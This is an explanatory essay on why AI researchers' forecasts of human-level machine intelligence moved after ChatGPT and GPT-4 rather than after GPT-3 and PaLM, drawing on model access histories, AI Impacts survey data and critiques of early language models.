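# Why AI researchers' views shifted after ChatGPT rather than after GPT-3

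## The releases from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the question of timing

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, how to continue any piece of writing. Between 2020 and 2023, a few of these programs changed what many AI researchers expected of the field. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3, in April 2022. GPT-3 and PaLM could already do much of what surprised researchers about ChatGPT and GPT-4, but surveys and public statements show that most of the change in researchers' views came in 2023. Part of the explanation for this delay of up to three years is who could use which model, and when.

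### Models, parameters and prompts

A language model estimates which small piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. It writes by adding that piece to the end and repeating the process. Developers train a model by feeding it text and adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its guesses improve. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to OpenAI's 2020 announcement that it had licensed the model to Microsoft. Google's Pathways Language Model (PaLM) has 540 billion (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022).

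A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues a prompt (the text a user types in) as if it were the start of a document, even when the prompt is a question. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting the pattern of some random web page. Users can get around this with few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern. Developers can get around it with instruction tuning, which trains a base model further to do what a request asks. OpenAI's version, InstructGPT, relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher in comparisons. Given the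 same request, InstructGPT produced a short, childlike answer about people who went to the Moon and took pictures.

Researchers call these ways of getting a model to show an ability it has "elicitation". A model can have an ability long before anyone sees it clearly. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from its original training on text, that RLHF did not raise its exam scores, and that the base model needed careful prompting before it would even answer the exam questions. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it may not hold for other models.

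### Who could use what, and when

OpenAI researchers described GPT-3 in a paper at the end of May 2020. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened a private test of the model through an API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to a model on the company's computers and receive text back. Outsiders had to apply, and they could not download the model. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because the income would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off people who misused it. Access for academics was even more limited. OpenAI admitted "a very limited number of researchers" to its academic programme, among them groups at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, when it counted tens of thousands of applicants.

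In 2020 most researchers knew GPT-3 from the paper and from what they saw on other people's screens. *Generation Text*, a round-up of the testers' reactions, describes them getting the model to write business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code, among other things. Quanta Magazine later interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. One of them, Liam Dugan of the University of Pennsylvania, said having access was like having a secret that he could share just by bringing someone over to his laptop.

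OpenAI removed the waiting list for the GPT-3 API on 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the private test began. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

InstructGPT is harder to date because OpenAI released it in stages. API users got an early version in January 2021. The InstructGPT models became the API's default on 27 January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), followed on 4 March. By the end of January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, any developer in a supported country could sign up without waiting and get a model that followed instructions by default. Lack of access alone therefore doesn't easily explain the timing. But the service was still aimed at developers and charged for use,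 and few other people had any reason to try it.

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022 with results on hundreds of tasks but no way for outsiders to try it. Huffman and Woodward (2023) announced an API in *PaLM API & MakerSuite* on 14 March 2023, but Google offered only an "efficient" model, smaller in size and capabilities, to selected developers in a private preview. For the eleven months between the two announcements, outside researchers had to rely on Google's own reports to judge PaLM.

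OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview on a web page (OpenAI, 2022). It had adapted ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. Some employees expected little of it, and Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports a worry inside the company that a chatbot on a two-year-old model might seem boring. (GPT-3 was two years old, but the model OpenAI adapted was less than a year old.) Meta had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, months earlier, and it had flopped, according to the same article. Two other competing chatbots were not open to the general public. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, Google was trying out LaMDA in a test environment, and the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind had decided against releasing Sparrow for security reasons.

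Estimates of how many people used ChatGPT in those first two months vary. Khaleej Times cites two people with knowledge of the figures for more than 30 million users, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) repeats estimates of 100 million in January 2023. Even the lower figure is orders of magnitude larger than the tens of thousands of developers OpenAI had counted on its platform in late 2021.

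OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). Access was again partial. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it up to a cap, developers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI subsidised access for people studying AI safety or AI's effects on society. Some members of the public had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, since Microsoft said that the preview of its new Bing search engine had been running on the model for the previous six weeks (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded*). On 6 July 2023, OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to all paying API customers (SiliconANGLE, 2023, *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability*). OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* mentioned millions of requests for access since March.

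OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it, so some version of the model must have existed by about September 2022. People inside OpenAI were therefore already working with GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI staff, professors with early API access and professors without it first saw GPT-4 at different times.

### Forecasts, fears and public statements

People who say that researchers' views shifted may have any of three things in mind.

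One is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, stated as a date or probability. Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers depend a good deal on the definition, so a date for HLMI is not comparable to a date for a looser idea of "general AI".

Another is an estimate of danger, such as the probability that advanced AI does catastrophic harm. This estimate can change separately from the forecast. In April 2022 the blog New Savanna (2022) discussed how forecasters had come to expect an early form of general AI much sooner. It called the technical news behind the change very interesting, but added that its author was not worried about rogue AI. Someone else could still expect general AI to be far off but grow more afraid of it, perhaps after seeing how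 companies behave under competition.

The third is willingness to speak in public, which can change independently of the other two. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a long-standing critic of claims that language models understand anything, told Quanta Magazine that she counted five workdays without media contact between January and June 2023. She became much more visible, but her opinion did not change. She would therefore appear to be part of the shift in a count of press statements but not in a survey of beliefs.

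### From an ability to a stated view

For a researcher to announce in the spring of 2023 that machines may match people within twenty years, a model had to have a striking ability, and the researcher had to see it, revise an estimate because of it, and say so publicly. A delay at any of these steps would produce the same late announcement, but each delay would leave different evidence elsewhere.

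| Step | Proposed cause of the delay | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| The ability exists | GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3 and PaLM could not | The older models fail the same tasks even with the best prompting |
| A researcher sees it | Few people had access, and base models hid their abilities from casual users | People with early access changed their minds well before the rest |
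| The researcher revises an estimate | One impressive model was weak evidence, and a run of them was stronger | People who knew GPT-3 well held still until later models came |
| The researcher says so | Colleagues disapproved, or no one was asking | Private or anonymous answers from before 2023 already match the public statements of 2023 |

How far an observation should change someone's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a model correctly answers a question whose answer appears all over the web, that should change few minds, because a program that had merely memorised the web and a program that could reason would both get it right. A correct answer to a puzzle invented that morning is much harder to explain by memory. Two researchers could look at the same GPT-3 output, disagree about whether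 memory could explain it, and reasonably reach different estimates.

The possible causes at the last step are social. Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. Pluralistic ignorance means that members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately think. People who hold a common opinion may then keep quiet because each believes it is rare.

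Several proposed causes act at more than one step. Free access to ChatGPT let more researchers see what a model could do, and it also led many journalists to contact them, which bears on whether they spoke publicly. Instruction tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to see, but if it added new ones, it belongs at the first step. People also don't always take the steps in order. Interviewers asked Dugan, then in his second year as a doctoral student, where the technology was heading. He told Quanta Magazine that he did not know, and that he would of course answer confidently.

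### Where the premise is weaker than it sounds

"Researchers changed their minds in 2023" describes a tendency with plenty of exceptions on both sides of the date.

GPT-3 shocked some researchers immediately. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, joined the private test in 2020 and tried the model on problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce a student's five years of work in a month. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, tried to show his group that GPT-3 had only memorised things by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail, but conceded that it was "much more than a party trick". Sam Bowman, then at New York University, dates his change of view to before GPT-3, when he was checking benchmark results for other people's models and saw simple ideas win because someone had made them bigger. All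 three were recalling these events years later. Callison-Burch and Potts describe what they came to think the model could do but give no date for human-level AI, so their accounts are better evidence of early shock than of an early forecast. Callison-Burch also says he failed to predict ChatGPT and was only better prepared for it.

According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, The Verge compared GPT-3 to auto-complete in 2020 while also suggesting it might be a first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as generally competent as a person.

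Some prominent researchers, however, did not change their views in 2023. Bender still regards the turn to chatbots as a dead end. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen who edits the field's main reviewing system, told Quanta Magazine that she was not concerned because she did not think anyone had solved the problem of language.

Forecasts had begun to move before ChatGPT, at least among people who forecast as a hobby or profession. In July 2020, Metaculus (2020), a website that collects and scores predictions, asked its users what date its top forecasters would give for the first AGI on 1 July 2022. The answer was June 2030, about five years sooner than users had expected those forecasters to say. In April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that three announcements had prompted the earlier date for the early form of general AI: PaLM, the image generator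 DALL-E 2, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how to divide computing power between larger models and more data. Metaculus users are not a sample of AI researchers, and many of them follow AI news far more closely than a working academic has time to. Still, their dates moved earlier in the spring of 2022 in response to announcements, when hardly any of them could have tried PaLM.

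## When researchers' forecasts moved

Metaculus users moved their forecasts for general AI to earlier dates in the spring of 2022. That June, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, began surveying people who publish AI research, and they gave almost the same date that researchers had given in 2016. When AI Impacts asked again in October 2023, the forecast date was thirteen years earlier. Much of the evidence that researchers changed their minds in 2023 comes from these two surveys, so it matters how AI Impacts ran them and whether something other than a change of mind could explain the difference.

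### Whom AI Impacts asked

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time her team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading venues, which in 2016 and 2022 were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 replied. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

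In 2023 the team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that it wouldn't especially attract people with strong views about AI's dangers. Each survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the same words. It asked respondents to judge whether such machines were possible, regardless of whether anyone would use them. It also told them to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

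### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asks each person for three points on a curve. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, say in how many years they would give HLMI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the longest period is 50 years. The 40 was a slip in the first survey, and the team kept it so that the waves would match.)

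The team then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that HLMI arrives t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), and the probability that it has already arrived by then rises from zero towards 100% as t increases. Because only two numbers can be adjusted to fit three points, the curve usually passes near the points but not through all of them.

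Last, the team averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that HLMI exists within t years, the probability for a group of n people is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The headline date is when the respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, rather than the date a typical respondent gives. Suppose one person is 90% sure of HLMI within twenty years and two others put the chance at 30%. The average is 50%, so the headline would be "twenty years", even though two of the three think HLMI is unlikely by then. The 10% date is even less representative, since one person in ten who is certain that HLMI is very close can bring the average to 10% even if everyone else puts the chance at zero.

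Such answers can be combined in other ways, and AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse them. The choice of method affects the date much more than the change between two waves, as long as the team treats both waves alike. For instance, the date from the 2022 wave was first calculated as 2059, then became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

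### Flat for six years, then thirteen years at once

Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks a smaller group about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the aggregate dates for both. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey wave that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

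| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 row matters most. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of the same study (2025), date that survey to between 12 June and 3 August 2022. By then GPT-3 was two years old and open to developers without a waiting list, and PaLM was ten weeks old. If either model had changed the minds of a large share of the field, the effect should appear in this row, but it doesn't. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, so the forecast date moved only one year earlier.

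The 2022 respondents also put the 10% date for HLMI four years later than respondents had in 2016, and the date for full automation 26 years later. AI Impacts asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% said yes. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, 56% did, and in 2023, 60% did.

Forecasts were about the same in 2016 and 2022, but they could have moved in between. Disappointments in the late 2010s could have pushed dates later, and GPT-3 could then have pulled them back. A survey from just before GPT-3 would help, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019. They re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whereas AI Impacts invites a new list of authors each time. But they also changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many other questions. Because answers are so sensitive to wording, AI Impacts' *2022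 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of their data as not directly comparable. Similar forecasts in 2016 and 2022 could hide a modest effect of GPT-3. They are unlikely to hide one as large as the 2023 shift, because something else would have had to push forecasts about as far in the opposite direction.

Researchers' forecast dates kept moving earlier after October 2023, but more slowly. For the December 2024 wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. According to Portfolio, it analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Their date for HLMI was 2042. The last three waves were about fourteen months apart, and the date came forward by thirteen years between the first two and by five between the last two. The larger shift coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4.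 The smaller one came when chatbots were already familiar, so whatever was changing researchers' forecasts continued to do so after the novelty was gone.

### Whether something else explains the thirteen years

The shift in forecasts doesn't seem to come from the most obvious explanation, that AI Impacts changed its list of venues between 2022 and 2023. People who publish at AAAI or IJCAI might expect HLMI sooner, but Grace and colleagues looked only at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the earlier waves, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

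The mix of respondents could have changed in other ways. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than everyone else, so a survey with more of them would give an earlier date. But this could move the date by at most about eleven years, and only if the sample had gone from including none of them to consisting entirely of them. A change in seniority wouldn't explain an earlier date either, because neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on forecasts.

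The 85% who didn't answer may well differ from those who did, but this could explain the shift only if the difference changed a lot between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. After ChatGPT, the people most impressed by it may have become keener to fill in surveys about the future of AI. The vague invitation makes this less likely, though it did say that the survey was about AI progress. Grace reports in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that about 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people gave up once they saw what it was about.

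Question wording changes the level of the forecast much more than any of this does. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Asking about full automation of occupations instead of tasks gave 93 years. The team also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate into the future gave a median of 19 years. Gaps this large between near-identical questions are a good reason not to take 2047 seriously as a prediction. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ so much, since a machine that can do every task should be close to doing every job.

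The change in the forecasts is more reliable than the forecasts themselves, because the team asked both versions of the question in both waves and gave them equal weight. Even the half of the 2023 sample with the longer forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both halves combined in 2022. Among people who named years, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also tested the difference in averages after trimming the most extreme answers. If the two waves had held the same expectations, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand tries.

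No test on these data can show whether respondents interpreted the wording the same way in both years. In 2022, "unaided machines can accomplish every task" might have suggested a warehouse full of robots, and in 2023 a much better ChatGPT. A respondent whose interpretation changed in this way would give an earlier date in 2023 partly because the question had come to mean something easier.

### Distant dates, near dates and single tasks

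The 10% date for HLMI moved two years earlier and the 50% date moved thirteen, but comparing those numbers directly is misleading because a date only a few years away has little room to move closer. It is fairer to compare how long the wait from 2023 would have been under the old forecast with how long it was under the new one.

| Forecast | Wait on the 2022 date | Wait on the 2023 date | Reduction |
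|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 6 years | 4 years | 33% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 37 years | 24 years | 35% |
| 10% chance of full automation | 27 years | 14 years | 48% |
| 50% chance of full automation | 141 years | 93 years | 34% |

The top row is rough because rounding to whole years matters when the wait is so short, but all four waits shrank by a third or more. We would expect this if researchers had decided that AI was moving about one and a half times as fast as they had assumed, since a faster pace shortens every wait by the same proportion. Nobody asked them whether they had reasoned this way, and averages can show a pattern that no individual follows. Still, the similar proportions mean that the small movement in the 10% date is not evidence against the thirteen-year shift. The two later waves show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the wait for HLMI falling by about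 22% and the wait for full automation by about 20%, counted from 2024.

Forecasts for single tasks are harder to reconcile with this. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, four per person, and 32 of them were the same as in 2022. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the repeated tasks and later for 11, and on average they came forward by 1.0 year. One year would be a third of the wait only if a typical task had been three years away, but the dates in the team's chart run from about 2025 to 2035. So the forecast for AI doing everything moved more than the forecasts for particular tasks, even in proportion to the wait.

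The list of tasks is part of the reason. The team kept every task from 2016, including those AI had arguably already done, and forecasts for those tasks couldn't move much earlier. The list also includes folding laundry, playing Angry Birds, playing StarCraft from video of the screen and beating people in a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot. Even researchers astonished by GPT-4's results would have had little reason to change their forecasts for a task like folding laundry.

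Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare. Yet in 2023 they expected machines to do *every* task fourteen years sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The dates for machines to do the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher all moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only the date for AI researcher was earlier than in 2016. If researchers had built their HLMI forecasts by adding up particular abilities, the forecasts for HLMI and for individual tasks should mostly have moved together.

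Researchers' answers to the general question seem more likely to reflect an overall impression, such as how fast the field is moving or whether a single method will carry over from one task to the next. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would plausibly change that impression, because people could watch one program write code, explain a joke and draft a letter. A less flattering possibility is that the excitement of the moment affects answers to a vague question about the distant future but not to a concrete one about LEGO. The task data fit both explanations, but the answers about danger help to choose between them.

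### Estimates of danger

AI Impacts asks about bad outcomes in two ways. It first asks all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (e.g. human extinction). It later asks each respondent one of several more direct questions, such as the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

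While the forecasts for HLMI moved by a third of the remaining wait, these answers barely changed, and some of them fell.

- On the direct question about future AI advances, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%.
- On a version about people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10% both times, and the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%.
- On the question about five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%.

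Grace's *FAQ* adds that the median for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2016 as in 2023. Only 149 people answered the first of the direct questions in 2022, so a rise of three or four points in the mean could have gone unnoticed, but a rise as large as the change in dates would have been noticed.

Other beliefs about what would follow HLMI were just as steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher saw a 20% chance of an explosive increase in the rate of technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

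Researchers changed their view of AI timelines but kept more or less the same view of AI's dangers, which counts against the idea that the 2023 respondents were simply swept up in the excitement. The months before the survey were full of warnings, including two widely signed open letters about AI's risks. If the public mood had affected every answer, the extinction questions would be the first place to look for it. The alarm in the press in the spring of 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what the average author at these conferences had come to think. Some individuals did become much more worried, but too few to move the average.

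Researchers' estimates of the danger did rise later. In December 2024 the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%, up two points. The doubling overstates the change, because people answer this sort of question in round numbers, mostly 5 or 10, and the median can jump from one to the other when a fairly small number of people change their answers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% across all wordings in 2024. Portfolio also reports that the share who would feel most optimistic if AI developed "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. If concern really did increase, it did so at least a year after the large shift in forecast dates.

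A long-standing objection is that people who worry about AI are more likely to take surveys about it. Grace replies that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% in 2023. The objection matters less for the question of timing, because a steady surplus of worried people would raise the forecasts in every wave by a similar amount.

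### Forecasters who were ahead of the researchers

Metaculus users changed their forecast dates after the announcements in the spring of 2022. The researchers AI Impacts contacted that June had seen the same announcements, but their forecasts did not change on average.

The comparison is loose, though, because Metaculus users were estimating an early form of general AI, which is much easier to reach than machines that do every task more cheaply than people. They can also change a forecast the day a paper comes out, whereas a researcher who gets an AI Impacts survey may be thinking about the date of HLMI for the first time in years, or ever. Part of the researchers' delay could therefore be that most of them had no forecast to update until somebody asked for one. In that case, the summer 2022 survey recorded old impressions, and by autumn 2023 a year of talk about AI had made nearly everyone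 think the question over. The results would look the same whether researchers had learned something new or had only thought about the question more.

Forecasters and specialists still disagree, at least on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

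The groups nearly agreed about the months just ahead. The institute also asked for the length of the longest software tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Neither question is about HLMI, so these answers do not show whether experts have changed their forecasts of when it will arrive since December 2024.

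The experts also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives an example from the institute's panel in 2025. Asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. The review also notes that experts have no track record at predicting general AI, so nobody can yet check which of them are well calibrated. This limits what we can learn about AI from the surveys, but they are still decent evidence of what researchers believed at the time, which is what matters for the timing of the shift.

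### One interval, many events

AI Impacts closed one survey on 3 August 2022 and opened the next on 5 October 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude. The two open letters also came out, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to work on AI rules. Any or all of these events could have changed a researcher's forecast.

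GPT-4 came fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and AI Impacts ran no survey in between. A survey in February 2023 would have helped separate their effects. If researchers had already forecast 2047 by then, ChatGPT would get the credit for the shift. Since it was not much more capable than models developers could already use, the explanation would have to be its format, its price or the attention it got. If researchers had still forecast 2060, GPT-4 and what followed would look like the cause, and the delay since GPT-3 would be easier to defend as a reasonable wait for stronger evidence. A forecast halfway between would have been consistent with both explanations.

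AI Impacts told respondents to its summer 2022 survey that it would anonymise the results, so a researcher who privately expected HLMI by the 2040s risked little by saying so. The average forecast was 2060. Fear of colleagues' opinions can explain why researchers stayed quiet in public, but it is a weak explanation for late forecasts in an anonymous survey. By the middle of 2022, most of these researchers had either not looked closely at what GPT-3 and PaLM could do, or had looked and not found it a reason to change their forecast.

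## Why GPT-3 and PaLM moved so few researchers

GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers whose sums hardly ever appeared in its training text, and PaLM could explain a joke that was not on the web. Yet researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in the summer of 2022 gave almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as researchers had in 2016. They had some sound reasons, since GPT-3 also answered that the sun has one eye, and nobody could be sure whether its successes came from reasoning or from recalling its enormous training text. But some of GPT-3's apparent limits came from how people worded their requests.

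### What OpenAI reported about GPT-3

Before GPT-3, researchers usually got good results on a language task by fine-tuning, or training a model further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 without any further training. They described the task in the prompt and included no worked examples, one, or as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of trivia questions correctly with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples. The second score matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up.

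The arithmetic results were harder to explain as recall. The team generated 2,000 random problems of each kind. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems about half the time and scored under 10% on everything else. To see whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, the team searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes also included forgetting to carry the one, which suggests it was trying to calculate the answers rather than recall them.

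OpenAI also tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing. It had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines from a news site, then asked around 80 Americans to tell these from the real ones. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught deliberately bad articles from a weaker model 86% of the time. GPT-3 needed three real news articles in its prompt to write the articles. Without them, it often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies.

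The GPT-3 paper also reported poor results. The model could not spell a word backwards. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 given examples did about as well as BERT, a 2018 Google model, that had been fine-tuned for the test. On a harder version, the smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored at chance, and the full model showed what the paper called "signs of life" in one of three rounds. A researcher who worked on this kind of inference could reasonably conclude that a model over 500 times the size of BERT had done almost nothing for their area.

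### What Google reported about PaLM

Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English tasks. They also tested it on 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 new tests for language models, and it scored higher on average than people who had attempted the same tasks.

PaLM's result on school mathematics stood out most. GSM8K is a set of thousands of word problems for children aged nine to twelve, who solve about 60% of them. PaLM solved 58%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and given a calculator and a program that checked the answers. PaLM needed only eight worked examples in its prompt, each showing the steps as well as the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

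PaLM could explain a joke that depends on two meanings of "pod". Tech Brew's *Google debuts a 540 billion parameter language model that outperforms GPT-3* (2022) explains that the word can mean a group of whales or a group of Google's TPU chips. The Decoder's *Google PaLM giant language AI can explain jokes* reports that the instruction "Explain this joke", with a mark showing where the joke began, was enough to get a suitable explanation, though Google had also put two examples in the prompt. PaLM could also pick out the film *WALL-E* from a list when shown emojis of a robot, a cockroach, a seedling and the Earth.

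Since the joke was new, PaLM could not have copied the explanation from the web. But Google chose the joke, and outsiders could not test PaLM on others.

### One more large model

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Researchers who expected larger models to lead to human-level machines would have predicted that GPT-3 would beat GPT-2, and so would researchers who expected the gains from size to run out a few years later. Just learning that GPT-3 was better gave neither group much reason to change its mind.

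Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the field's background assumption was that models of this type would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. GPT-3 was a problem for that assumption, but people could keep it by moving the limit from BERT to GPT-3.

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with size. Narang and Chowdhery found that PaLM's scores rose with size in much the same way as earlier models' had, and they saw no sign of levelling off. By the summer of 2022, the objection that the evidence came from only one model was no longer a good one. A better objection was that nobody could say how far along this trend a machine would match people at everything, so even a reader who was sure the trend would continue could not use it to predict when that would happen.

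### Fluent text without understanding

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 didn't know what it was talking about. Marcus was a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies, and Davis was a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had not given them access despite repeated requests, so a colleague who had it ran their tests. In one test, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

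They attributed such mistakes to "a massive act of cutting and pasting", in which GPT-3 stitches together variations on text it has seen. They suggested that phrases like "You are now dead" often follow passages in which someone with a cold drinks something they can't smell.

These examples showed that GPT-3 could fail but not how often. Marcus and Davis published all their trials, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that the count was essentially meaningless. They had written the questions to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled sensibly.

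Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued more generally in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that when a language model's writing seems coherent, the reader is supplying the meaning. They reasoned that people understand each other by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and do this automatically with any text in a language they know, whereas a language model learns only from the form of text, with no listener and no intent to communicate. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to go together.

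On this view, OpenAI's news experiment is evidence about readers. If people find meaning in any fluent text, it's no surprise that they can't tell GPT-3's articles from real ones. This objection seems right about the news test, but it doesn't explain the arithmetic, where an answer is correct or not however the reader interprets it. Literal copying doesn't explain the arithmetic either, since only 17 of the 2,000 sums appeared in the training text. "Stitching together variations" might, but only because the phrase is loose enough to cover almost any output, so it can't be used to predict what the next model will do.

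Bender and colleagues also distrusted benchmarks, the field's standard tests of progress. They wrote that a large enough model might "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". Earlier work had found that some tests of understanding contained accidental clues, and that models did much worse once researchers removed them. Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuned systems could look better on benchmarks than they were, and reported that a few of GPT-3's scores might be inflated because its training text included test questions.

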